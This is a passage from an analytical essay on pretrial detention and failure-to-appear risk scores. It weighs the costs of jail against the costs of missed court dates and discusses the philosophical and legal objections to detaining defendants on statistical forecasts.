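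Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, also found that detention increased convictions in Philadelphia, though by a smaller amount, 6.6 percentage points. Stevenson estimates that detention added 140 days to people's sentences, whereas Dobbie and colleagues found no significant effect on incarceration after trial.

Some of the extra convictions may be of guilty people whose cases would otherwise have failed, and not everyone would count those as a harm. But wanting to get out of jail also gives innocent people a reason to plead guilty, so detention is a poor way to convict the right people.

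These estimates cover only defendants whom some judges would jail and others would release. In Philadelphia and Miami, this group made up about 13% of defendants and more often faced misdemeanour or non-violent charges. The estimates suit a court deciding whether to jail slightly fewer people, but they are much less useful for predicting what would happen if it released nearly everyone.

Brief stays may do harm too. In *Research roundup*, a review for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, Nam-Sonenstein (2024) argues that even one day in jail makes people more likely to miss court later. This and the 15.6-point fall in the table could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A person held until the case ends can hardly miss a hearing, while someone released after three days may have lost a job or a shelter bed and have more trouble attending.

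Detention may also harm children. A brief from the Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, reports that in counties where the 1990 detention rate was 10 points higher, children from poorer families ended up 0.66 percentiles lower in the income distribution as adults. The difference is small, and detention may not have caused it, because counties that jail more people may also differ in other ways that affect children.

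### What a missed hearing costs

Estimates of the cost of a missed hearing differ by a factor of about 100, mostly because some include the arrest and jail time that follow.

Wirkus and colleagues estimate that a missed misdemeanour hearing costs about $15 in court resources. They assume that a judge, clerk, court reporter and bailiff spend five minutes finding out that the defendant is absent and setting a new date, at a cost of $13 in pay, and add $2.35 for overheads. They call this a low estimate. It leaves out lawyers and police, and ten more minutes of a clerk's time on the paperwork would raise it to $23. They also cite an estimate of $1,496 from the non-profit ideas42, which includes the cost of issuing a warrant, sometimes making an arrest, and holding the person for up to a day.

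Most of what missed hearings cost Virginia comes from the response to the absence, according to Pew's figures. In 2023 they cost the state's courts about $635,000, its police $1.6 million and its jails $15 million, or 87% of the total. The total averages about $750 for each of an estimated 22,954 arrests for missing court. The true figure is higher, because the data omit jail time for the quarter of those arrested who stayed in custody until their cases ended.

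Using such figures to justify detention is partly circular, because a county would be jailing people before trial to save the expense of jailing them after a missed hearing. It could avoid much of that expense by sending them a new court date. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *High stakes mistakes*, only about a third of US jurisdictions give people a grace period to come back before they face consequences.

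None of these estimates includes the time lost by victims and witnesses, who may have to take another day off work and arrange childcare again. Law360's *Officers' Failure To Appear In Court Undermines Justice* reports that when a police officer misses court, the new date is usually at least a month away. A delay caused by a defendant may be just as hard on a victim who was ready to testify. This burden will be small at a routine first hearing and much larger on the day of a trial.

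The harm also depends on how soon the defendant returns. Most defendants in the 2009 felony figures who missed court returned within a year. In New Orleans, 58.5% of low-risk people who missed a date later returned on their own, according to court records in the Vera Institute of Justice's *Most pretrial defendants released to the community return to court*. The share may be lower among people with high scores.

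### Adding up the dollars

Yang (2018), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, a talk to judges, put the costs and benefits of detention for these borderline defendants side by side:

| Item | Amount per person detained |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of freedom | $158 to $2,015 |
| Lost earnings | $18,960 |
| Lost tax credits and unemployment benefits | $10,041 |
| Jail, 14.4 days at $20 a day | $288 |
| Net increase in future crime | $26,123 to $70,104 |
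| Fewer missed court dates, 15.6% of $1,185 | −$185 |
| Net cost | $55,385 to $101,223 |

The published version has nearly the same total, $55,143 to $99,124. The largest item, the cost of crime, is also the least certain. Dobbie and colleagues detected no net effect on crime, and in their main estimates detention prevented more rearrests before the case ended than it added afterwards. The large crime cost in the table must therefore depend heavily on which offences people committed and the dollar value assigned to each.

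Counting the lost benefits as a cost is also questionable, because taxpayers save the money the defendant loses. Without either item, the net cost is still about $19,000 to $21,000, roughly a hundred times the $185 gained from better attendance. Most of the remaining cost is lost earnings, and the 2016 working paper called its evidence on employment only suggestive.

If we also leave out lost earnings, the result depends on the value of freedom. At the low figure, about $11 per day of freedom, 14.4 days in jail cost $446 in total. With *F* at $1,185, the threshold would be 38%, and people who score 5 or 6 in New Mexico exceed it. At the high figure, the total is $2,303, and no score would be high enough.

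### Comparing jail with being a victim of crime

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson compared jail with crime directly, without using dollar values. They asked people to imagine both being in jail and being the victim of a crime, and to say which they would choose. They asked whether respondents would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary, and how much time in jail would be as bad as the burglary.

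| Time in jail | Equally bad crime, according to the median respondent |
| --- | --- |
| One day | Burglary |
| Three days | Robbery |
| One month | Aggravated assault |

The answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class, and people who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave similar ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because respondents who had experienced neither might have misjudged what both are like. But the choices were hypothetical, and a median doesn't show how much people's answers varied.

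Stevenson and Mayson then used the survey results to consider whether preventing violence could justify detention. In a study of the risk tool COMPAS, 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would therefore have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offence. Based on the survey responses, jailing them would do as much harm as 40 aggravated assaults. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk tool can identify people whose detention would be justified by the violence it prevents.

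Their article explicitly leaves out flight risk, and the survey has no question about missed hearings. The survey's value for time in jail still applies, because a month in a cell is equally bad whether the judge feared a robbery or a missed hearing. Missed hearings are much more likely than violence, at about 50% in the top New Mexico groups, but they usually do much less harm.

Defendants who stayed in jail waited a median of 68 days for their cases to end, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Felony Defendants in Large Urban Counties, 2009* (2013). By the survey's values, that is worse than an aggravated assault. To justify jailing someone who scores 6 and would otherwise get reminders, a missed court date would have to be at least 2.6 times as bad as those 68 days. That would make it worse than two aggravated assaults, and it's hard to see how a postponed hearing could be that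 bad, even if the victim and two witnesses each lost a day's pay.

Even one day in jail is hard to justify on this scale. It would prevent at most one missed hearing, and missing that hearing would have to be 2.6 times as bad as a burglary to outweigh the day in jail.

### When the risk is lasting flight

The case for jail is stronger if the defendant may disappear for good. The court may then never hold a trial, the victim would get no verdict, and a dangerous defendant would stay at large. A text message reminder is also unlikely to stop someone who has decided to leave.

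Let *q* be the probability of lasting flight and *L* its cost. Jail is then worth its cost if:

*qL* + (*p* − *q*)(1 − *r*)*F* > *D*

The second term covers ordinary missed hearings. If *F* is small compared with *D*, that term hardly matters, and the threshold for *q* is close to *D*/*L*.

In the 2009 felony figures, one in six of the people who missed court stayed away for a year. If the same share did so in New Mexico, about 9% of defendants who score 6 would disappear for that long. To justify jailing them all, *L* would have to be about 12 times *D*. Some people would accept that weighting for a murder charge, but hardly anyone would for shoplifting.

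The ratio probably doesn't hold for every kind of defendant, because flight and missed hearings follow different patterns across charges:

| Most serious charge | Missed court | Still missing after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 10% | Under 0.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 28% | 5% |
| Drug offences | 20% | 3% |

Few murder defendants get bail, so the first row may describe only a handful of people. Still, a court that judged risk by missed hearings would be far more concerned about car theft defendants than murder defendants, although both were equally likely to disappear for a year. The FTA score could not correct for this because it leaves out the charge.

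A judge may have much better evidence of flight than a score. Suppose the police find that a defendant has a false passport and a one-way ticket, and the judge puts the chance of flight at 80%. *L* would then need to be only 1.25 times *D* for jail to be worthwhile. The calculation can support detention in such a case, but because of the passport and ticket rather than the score.

### Whose costs count

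Some readers may think these sums give too much weight to the defendant, so the table ignores the defendant's losses and counts only public money. It shows the longest jail stay that would save as much public money as it costs, for a person who scores 6 and would otherwise get reminders. It uses two prices for a day in jail, the $20 from Yang's talk and the $145 that Pew reports for Virginia. The $20 probably covers only the extra cost of one more person, such as food, while the $145 is probably the average cost of a bed.

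| Cost of missing court | Longest stay at $20 a day | Longest stay at $145 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $15 (court time only) | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| $750 (Virginia, per arrest) | 14 days | 2 days |
| $1,185 (Yang) | 23 days | 3 days |
| $1,496 (ideas42) | 29 days | 4 days |

So a county that gave no weight to the people it jailed could justify some short stays, but not the 68 days that detained felony defendants typically wait, even at the lower price.

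Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts discount the harm to people they jail. One possible reason is that judges expect to subtract the time from a later sentence. That credit makes *D* smaller for people who would go to jail anyway, but not for those whose charges are later dropped or who would have received probation. According to Dobbie and Yang, one in five detained felony defendants in large counties have their charges dismissed or are acquitted.

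They find it harder to dismiss the argument that defendants deserve less concern because they created the risk themselves. The presumption of innocence counts against this argument. Many people who miss court also did not choose to, so they did not create the risk in the way the argument assumes.

### Whether jail deters other people from missing court

Dobbie and Yang warn that their estimate leaves out general deterrence, any effect of detention on people who are not in jail. If the prospect of jail made many other defendants attend their hearings, these calculations would understate the value of detention.

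If a missed court date costs $1,185, each detention would have to lead about 16 other people to attend court when they would otherwise have missed it, just to offset even the stripped-down net cost of $19,000.

Detention based on a forecast is also a weak deterrent, because people go to jail before missing a hearing in the current case. Attending now could lower their risk of detention in future, since past absences raise the score, but few defendants are likely to know how the score is calculated. A penalty for missing court gives a more direct reason to attend. According to the Prison Policy Initiative, every state except Illinois and Mississippi already has such penalties, including fines or imprisonment. The New York text messages that warned of a warrant reduced absences more than those that did not, so some people respond to the threat of consequences.

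Money bail is also supposed to give defendants an incentive to appear in court. Dobbie and Yang describe a study by Ouss and Stevenson of a Philadelphia reform that sharply reduced the use of money bail but left the overall release rate unchanged. Missed court dates did not rise significantly. This is evidence about the fear of losing money, and the fear of jail may have a stronger effect.

### Whether the costs can be compared at all

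If a court valued defendants' time by their wages, jailing a poor person would appear to cost less than jailing a rich one. People detained in Philadelphia and Miami earned an average of $4,524 a year from formal work, which would put the cost of a day in jail at about $12. Dollar values also tend to leave out things that matter but are hard to measure, such as a victim's wait for a verdict or the court's authority to make people answer a charge.

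That last interest deserves some weight. If most defendants ignored their court dates, courts could not try anyone, and the damage would be much greater than the sum of the wasted hearings. But in every place discussed so far, most released defendants attend, and one more absence does far less damage than a general collapse in attendance. A court that jailed nobody because of a score could still issue warrants for people who refuse to come.

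The central claim, that *D* is greater than *F*, doesn't require prices. A person only has to believe that two months in jail is worse than having to hold a hearing again. Someone who thinks the two can't be ranked would have to reject the calculation, but would also lose the usual argument for detention, that its benefit to the court outweighs the loss of liberty. People who object to detention on the basis of rights would limit it even where the benefit did outweigh that loss.

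## Whether a statistical forecast can justify jailing someone

Making a risk score more accurate weakens objections about error, but not objections about rights. If a county used a score that was never wrong, it would jail nobody who would have come to court. People could still object that it was locking up legally innocent defendants for something they had not yet done, or that it was in effect jailing them for being poor.

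### How likely is likely enough?

Criminal trials are designed to avoid one kind of mistake more than the other. By the usual maxim, from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffers. A bail court could use the same kind of ratio. If jailing someone who would have attended is *k* times as bad as releasing someone who misses court, jail is the better choice only when the probability of a missed hearing is above:

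*k*/(*k* + 1)

The threshold is 91% with Blackstone's ratio of ten, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. A county could pass this test more easily than the earlier comparison of costs, because the test counts no loss when the county jails someone who would have missed court.

About 52% of people with the highest FTA score, 6, missed court in the two New Mexico districts, and 32% did in Kentucky. Both rates are far below 91%. To justify jailing the Kentucky group, a court would have to believe that releasing one person who misses court is more than twice as bad as jailing one who would have appeared.

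Blackstone's ratio may be too strict here, since it concerns punishment. Mayson (2018), in *Dangerous Defendants*, notes that Blackstone accepted many more mistakes in preventive restraint than in punishment but gave no figure. Modern bail statutes don't give one either. Mayson argues that risk tools make this omission hard to ignore. In 1970 a critic of preventive detention could argue that nobody could predict which defendants would offend. Now the people who design a tool must choose a cutoff for "high risk". If detention follows from that label, their cutoff becomes the legal threshold, even if no legislature debated it.

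The figures for danger are much lower than those for missed hearings. When Mayson wrote, people in the top category of the federal tool had a 10% chance of rearrest before trial. Those with the PSA's violence flag had about an 8% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within six months. FTA scores reach higher probabilities mainly because missed hearings are more common. A court that set the same percentage threshold for both risks would therefore jail people more readily for the risk of missing a hearing, which is the less serious of the two.

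Some reformers would raise the standard of proof. The Square One Project's *The ‘Radical’ Notion of the Presumption of Innocence* (2020) proposes a "presumption of liberty" that only clear and convincing evidence could overcome. That would help, but it would not settle how high the risk of missing court must be to justify jail. A judge could be certain that a defendant belongs to a group in which half the members miss court and still have to decide whether 50% is high enough.

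Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that before deliberately harming someone we also need confidence that is both high and resilient, meaning that new information is unlikely to push it below the threshold. Confidence based on an FTA score is often not resilient. The woman in the earlier example scored 5, but if she was in hospital on the morning she missed court, which one phone call could confirm, that absence is almost no evidence about whether she will come next time. Her lawyer can raise such facts at a detention hearing, but only if the lawyer has had time to find them.

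### Illegitimate unless shown otherwise

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to making decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of their future outcomes. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of such systems, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS. They argue that seven flaws recur in these systems and that no technical fix removes them. For COMPAS, they report concrete evidence of six flaws and partial evidence of the seventh.

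The PSA is at the edge of this definition, since its points came from a regression but never change, and a judge makes the decision. Wang and colleagues accept that such boundaries blur, and write that their critique applies more strongly the more closely a system fits the definition. Most of the seven flaws still apply to the PSA's FTA score:

| Flaw | Does it apply to the FTA score? |
| --- | --- |
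| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Yes. The score gives no estimate of what jail, a reminder or a ride would change. |
| The measured outcome differs from the one that matters | Yes. Courts record missed hearings, not flight. |
| The data come from somewhere else | Yes. At the same score, the rate of missed court dates varies about twofold between places. |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Yes. About half or more of the people with the top scores attend. |
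| Accuracy differs between groups | In some places, most clearly in Pennington County. |
| People cannot contest the result | Partly. Anyone can check the sum, but staff must count an absence caused by a hospital stay. |
| People game the measure | Hardly. The main way to keep the score low is to come to court. |

Jorgensen explains why gaming a measure is sometimes harmless. A student who practises for a law school admission test becomes a better candidate, because the test measures skills that law students need. Similarly, a defendant who attends every hearing to protect their score is doing what the court wants.

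Wang and colleagues argue that, to be legitimate, a system that exercises power over people must at least achieve the goals its developers and users cite to justify it. For these systems, the goals are accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Because the flaws undermine all three, Wang and colleagues would presume that any such system is illegitimate until its developer or the agency using it shows otherwise. At present, they say, civil society has to prove harm case by case. They offer 27 questions for challenging a system.

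They would demand the most justification when the consequences are severe, when people cannot choose a different decision-maker, and when the decision imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity. Pretrial detention meets all three conditions. It seems reasonable to ask a county for local evidence before it jails people partly on a score, and many counties that use the PSA could not have provided that evidence when they adopted it.

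However, Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. They suggest alternatives such as lotteries, which they admit may not suit bail, and rules, adopted after public debate, that sort people into categories. A law that allows detention only for listed charges is one such rule. But a judge would still have to choose whom to detain among the people facing those charges, and a judge without a risk score also makes predictions that nobody has validated.

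### Judging people by what others did

Jorgensen quotes Ronald Dworkin, who argued in 1977 that detaining someone on an actuarial prediction, however accurate, "denies his claim to equal respect as an individual". If Dworkin is right, even a perfectly accurate score could not justify jailing someone.

It is harder to work out what this claim requires. A model with a thousand facts about a defendant produces a more personal forecast than the PSA does, yet most people who raise the objection would like that model even less, so the claim can't just be a demand for more personal treatment. Barbara Underwood's *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979) focuses on control. According to Jorgensen, Underwood thought predictors outside a person's control threaten their autonomy most. She also warned against using behaviour that people generally regard as private, which would rule out much of the phone and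 bank data that might improve forecasts.

Jorgensen reads the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Other people's wrongdoing should not make it acceptable to impose extra costs on you. She allows prediction in criminal law only under three conditions:

- people can deliberately control whether the factor applies to them;
- they can find out that it counts and roughly how;
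- any burden they cannot avoid brings larger benefits to the same people who bear it.

The FTA score meets the second condition, since APPR publishes the points. It does fairly well on the first, because most people can avoid missing court, and the FTA scale leaves out age, race, income and address. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) lists factors that can raise scores on other criminal justice tools, including parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence, which a defendant cannot control. But the FTA score also adds points for missing court when the summons never arrived, and for a charge that may still be pending only because the court is slow.

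The third condition is the hardest to meet. Jail harms the defendant and mainly benefits the court, the witnesses and the public, whereas a free ride to court benefits the person who gets it. Jorgensen concludes that the right rules out the most common uses of these tools in bail decisions, but not statistical prediction itself.

The classic reply is Frederick Schauer's argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence we think of as individual also rests on generalisations. A judge who jails a man because he has a false passport and a one-way ticket is relying on a belief about what people with false passports usually do. If that is acceptable, generalising is not wrong in itself.

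That seems right, but the passport still differs from a score. Getting the passport is a deliberate step toward fleeing, and anybody who does it can see why a court would care. A missed hearing falls in between, because it is the defendant's own past conduct, unlike growing up in a poor neighbourhood, but it may not have been deliberate.

### One person, many groups

A 50% rate of missed hearings among defendants who score 5 does not by itself mean that each of them has a 50% risk, because each also belongs to other groups that may have different rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group's rate to use the reference class problem.

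Suppose 400 people in a made-up county score 5, and half of them miss court:

| | Has children | No children | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 30 of 100 missed | 70 of 100 missed | 50% |
| 30 or over | 70 of 100 missed | 30 of 100 missed | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The score is perfectly calibrated for younger people, older people, parents and non-parents. Yet a 25-year-old mother belongs to a group in which only 30% miss court. If the county also knew whether she had a car, that figure might change again.

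Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses this problem against a popular argument about fairness. Many writers hold that if a score is calibrated for Black and white defendants separately, it "means the same thing" for both, so a judge can take it at face value. Hu replies that calibration by race doesn't show what a score means for a particular Black or white defendant, who also belongs to countless other groups. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for all of them. For example, one such group is everyone who scored 5 and then missed court, and its rate of missed court dates is 100%, whatever rate the county predicted for that score.

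A court cannot identify that last group until the hearings are over, so the group's existence is a poor reason to reject a forecast made at bail. The young mother's case is a better reason, because the court could know her age and whether she has children. But in practice the county would soon run out of past defendants to compare her with.

The reference class problem affects judges' own predictions as well as statistical scores. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that it arises for every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. A judge who thinks "people like her usually turn up" has also chosen a group, probably without noticing, so the problem is not a reason to prefer judges to scores. But a county that jails people whose predicted risk is above 50% is relying on its choice of which facts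 to count, as well as on the facts themselves.

### Innocence and the chance to comply

Defendants awaiting trial are legally innocent, but how much that limits their treatment before trial is disputed. Mayson explains that the Supreme Court treats the presumption of innocence as a rule about the burden of proof at trial, which does not apply to pretrial detention. On this reading, a forecast that a defendant will miss court does not conflict with the presumption, because innocent people miss court too and a judge who doubts that a defendant will appear has made no finding about the crime.

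Ferguson argues in *The Presumption of Innocence and Its Role in the Criminal Process* that the presumption should also apply outside the trial. Duff (2013) bases it on the trust that citizens owe each other and that the state owes them, in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* That trust could plausibly extend to future conduct, in which case a court should expect people to meet their obligations until they give it a reason to expect otherwise.

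In *Pre-Trial Detention and the Presumption of Innocence* (2013), Duff argues that detention fails to treat the defendant as a responsible agent, because it takes away the decision whether to appear in court, which a penalty for missing court would leave to him. This objection would apply even if the risk score were perfectly accurate. A man certain to skip his hearing would still be choosing to skip it, and the law normally responds to wrongs after people commit them. But Duff thinks that becoming a defendant brings new duties, which can justify some restrictions.

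The objection that jailing someone on a forecast disregards their choice fits missed hearings awkwardly, because someone who forgets the date, or whose employer won't let them leave, has not chosen to defy the court. A reminder or a different hearing time does more to respect their agency than a right to decide for themselves. The objection applies fully to a person who would stay away on purpose, but the court also has the most to lose in that case. This suggests that courts should offer help first, issue a warrant if the person still stays away, and jail those who have shown that they will not come.

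### If we wouldn't jail a stranger, why jail a defendant?

Mayson imagines a state that runs a risk tool on the criminal records of people who visit its Department of Motor Vehicles for driving licences. The state sends anyone with at least a 16% predicted chance of arrest in the next six months to short-term detention. Most people would be appalled, but 16% was the rearrest rate for defendants in the high-risk category of Florida's pretrial tool. Mayson asks why that risk is enough to jail a defendant if it isn't enough to jail someone renewing a licence.

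Her answer, which she calls the parity principle, is that the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant for general dangerousness than to restrain an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. The charge may be evidence that the defendant is riskier, but the principle compares people whose risk is equal after that evidence is counted.

Defenders of the usual practice need some other difference. They might argue that probable guilt makes a defendant deserve less protection, that anyone who breaks the law accepts detention as a known consequence, or that people who have acted dangerously owe others some reassurance. Mayson objects that each argument relies on the defendant having committed the crime, which nobody has yet proved. Fewer than 70% of felony arrests lead to a conviction.

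The parity principle does not ban preventive detention. Governments already quarantine people with infectious diseases and commit some mentally ill people to hospital. Mayson suggests that the threshold for a defendant can be no lower than a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months. Some scholars, including Christopher Slobogin, defend detention based on danger alone. They could accept parity and conclude that a sufficiently dangerous visitor to the licence office may be detained too.

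Mayson says in a footnote that the question about danger does not arise for flight, because only people in the pretrial process pose that risk. Unlike the visitor to the licence office, a defendant has a court date to miss, and has a duty to attend whether innocent or guilty. A court can therefore enforce this duty without assuming that the defendant committed the crime, an assumption that weakened the arguments about danger.

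Courts can also order witnesses and police officers to appear, and in Philadelphia both missed hearings more often than defendants did. If a score gave an officer a 50% chance of missing the next hearing, hardly anyone would jail the officer until then, even though the case might fail without the officer's testimony. Federal law does allow courts to detain important witnesses, but generally not when a recorded deposition would be enough.

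A defendant may have more to gain than a witness from staying away, and a trial normally cannot begin without the defendant. These differences could justify stricter treatment of someone who is likely to flee or disappear before trial. They matter much less for a routine hearing that the court can reschedule for the next week. So although Mayson's argument doesn't directly cover missed court dates, a similar comparison between defendants and witnesses shows that a duty to attend and a high chance of missing one date are not enough to justify jail.

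The duty may justify milder measures. *Pretrial Detention and the Right to Be Monitored* (Wiseman, 2014) argues that defendants who are not dangerous have a right to electronic monitoring in place of detention. According to Mayson, Duff would also allow restraint of defendants who have demonstrated a propensity to abscond. Before treating a high FTA score as such a demonstration, a court would have to check whether the past absences were deliberate.

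### Unequal policing, poverty and the Pretrial Justice Institute

Risk tools use past arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where police patrol and whom prosecutors charge. This objection was a major reason the Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had promoted the tools, came out against them in 2020. That November, in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, it cited a stronger commitment to racial equity and a belief that the tools do not deal adequately with bias in the system. Many other reformers who had welcomed the tools now want to abolish them, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Risk Assessment Instruments as a Part of Bail Reform*.

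The institute goes through common inputs one at a time. Two of them appear in the FTA score:

- **Pending charges.** In 10,753 San Francisco cases, those of Black defendants took 90 days on average and those of white defendants 77.5. A case that stays open 16% longer is more likely to be open still if the police arrest the person again.
- **Convictions.** About 8% of all adults have a felony conviction, compared with 33% of Black men. The institute attributes part of this gap to police sweeps and mass arrests in neighbourhoods of colour.

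Each of these adds only one point, while past missed hearings can add five. Poverty may therefore matter more than policing for the FTA score. According to the institute, 36% of people arrested once in a year had incomes below $10,000, as did 49% of those arrested more than once. Poverty makes it harder to get to court, and each absence raises the next score.

Unequal policing can make a person's record misleading, so that the score overstates their risk. Better data could reduce that error, but an accurate score can still be unfair. If people without cars miss court more often, even a perfect score would flag them more often, and a county that jailed people based on that score would add jail to the disadvantages that made them likely to miss court.

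Biased policing affects data on missed court dates somewhat less than data on new arrests, because absences are observed in court and don't depend on whom the police stop. Judges still have discretion over warrants.

The institute also makes a weaker argument based on the FTA scale's AUC in Kentucky, noting that many disciplines consider anything under 0.7 poor. But an AUC does not show how often a high-risk label is wrong. The institute makes a better point about how tools present risk. Most report the chance of failure, whereas Colorado's reports the chance of success, giving a 51% court appearance rate for its highest-risk group. A judge might react differently to that figure than to a red box marked "high risk".

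A group of criminologists and law professors led by James Austin, Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan answered that the tools "can support the effectiveness of other reform efforts", as the University of Virginia reported. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) then reviewed the research and defended the tools against three complaints: that they are inaccurate, that they are racially biased, and that they increase detention and racial disparities.

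The trials in Dane County and Utah partly support defenders of risk scores on detention, since neither found that showing judges the PSA led to much more jailing. The evidence on racial bias is more mixed, with some places showing no racial difference at a given score and Pennington County showing a severe one. These studies cannot resolve the complaint that an accurate score may punish poverty, because that disagreement is about fairness rather than data.

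### What would replace the scores?

If a court stops using a score, its judges still have to guess who will come back. Gouldin notes that judges tend to overestimate the risks of release and lean toward detention because they are risk-averse. A judge's private guess is also harder to challenge than a score calculated from published point values. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* found that people who got no feedback on their predictions did clearly worse than a statistical model. Judges rarely get prompt feedback on theirs.

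This reply works well against objections about error. It is weaker against objections about rights, because a judge who jails someone on a hunch is also jailing that person for something they haven't done. If detaining people on a forecast is wrong, it is wrong whether a judge or an algorithm makes the forecast, and the remedy is to detain fewer people. Jorgensen comments that if algorithms would improve bail decisions, that is stronger evidence that unaided decisions are distorted than that algorithms are fair.

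Dropping scores could also preserve money bail. In November 2020, the month the Pretrial Justice Institute published its case, California voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced money bail with a system based on risk assessment. Civil rights campaigners who distrusted the algorithms opposed the measure, as did the bail industry, and money bail stayed. Jorgensen's argument also counts against money bail. She cites a median annual income of $15,109 for people held because they could not pay a bond, so money bail burdens the poor most and gives them nothing in return.

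Illinois replaced money bail with a law that allows detention only on narrow grounds, and it did not base the new system on a risk score. In practice, other states need to know whether a score would lead their judges to release more people than such a law would on its own.

### Scores that can release but never detain

A middle position is to let a low score count in favour of release but give a high score no weight. Slobogin's *Just Algorithms* (2021) defends risk tools largely as a way to reduce incarceration, and a release-only rule would limit courts to using them for that purpose. The rule would also avoid the main objections about rights, since nobody would be jailed because of a forecast. Mistakes would be less serious too, because at worst a court would rely on a low score to release someone who then misses court.

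In the New Mexico districts, for example, courts could automatically release everyone with a score of 1 or 2. That would cover 55% of the defendants in the study, of whom about 14% missed court. Judges would decide the other cases without seeing a score.

Even so, judges would know from the rule that any defendant who reached them had scored at least 3. Of people with those scores, 38% missed court, compared with 25% of all defendants. A judge who knew this might detain more defendants. To prevent that, the county could send some low scorers to the judge at random, but that would delay the release of people it meant to free.

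Jorgensen worries that release-only rules may help the better-off first, because low scores go mostly to people with fewer signs of disadvantage. Once only poor and marginalised people remain in jail, political pressure for further reform may fade, so she thinks a partial fix could be worse than none. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because rejecting partial fixes would keep some people in jail now for the sake of a reform that might never come. Her concern is still a good reason to keep checking who remains in jail.

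The Pretrial Justice Institute also holds that courts should not use scores to decide detention, but it reports that 73% of counties with a tool did so, according to its 2019 survey. Legislatures and courts have placed some limits on the practice:

| State | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Illinois | A risk tool may not be the sole basis for denying release. Defence lawyers must receive the scoring information and may challenge the tool. |
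| New Jersey | In *State v. Mercedes* (2018), the state supreme court held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, except where the law presumes detention. |
| New York | Under the 2019 bail law, tools must be validated regularly and free from discrimination, and the validation documents must be public on request. |
| Idaho | A 2019 law opened the tools' data and records to inspection and barred developers from using trade secrecy to withhold them in a criminal case. |

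New Jersey's ruling came after Mayson criticised the state for allowing detention on the tool's recommendation alone. The New York and Idaho laws mostly concern openness and testing. They make a bad tool easier to expose, but a judge can still rely on one that works well.

The Illinois "sole basis" rule is easy to satisfy, since a judge can usually name a second reason. Another part of the same law limits FTA scores more. To detain someone over the risk of non-appearance, prosecutors must prove a high likelihood of "willful flight", which the law defines as intentional conduct meant to avoid prosecution. Under the law, isolated missed hearings alone are not evidence of that risk. The woman with a score of 5 got four of those points for missing court on one morning, so in Illinois those four points alone could not support her detention.

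None of these laws fully adopts the release-only position, because none requires courts to keep a high score from the judge until after the detention decision.
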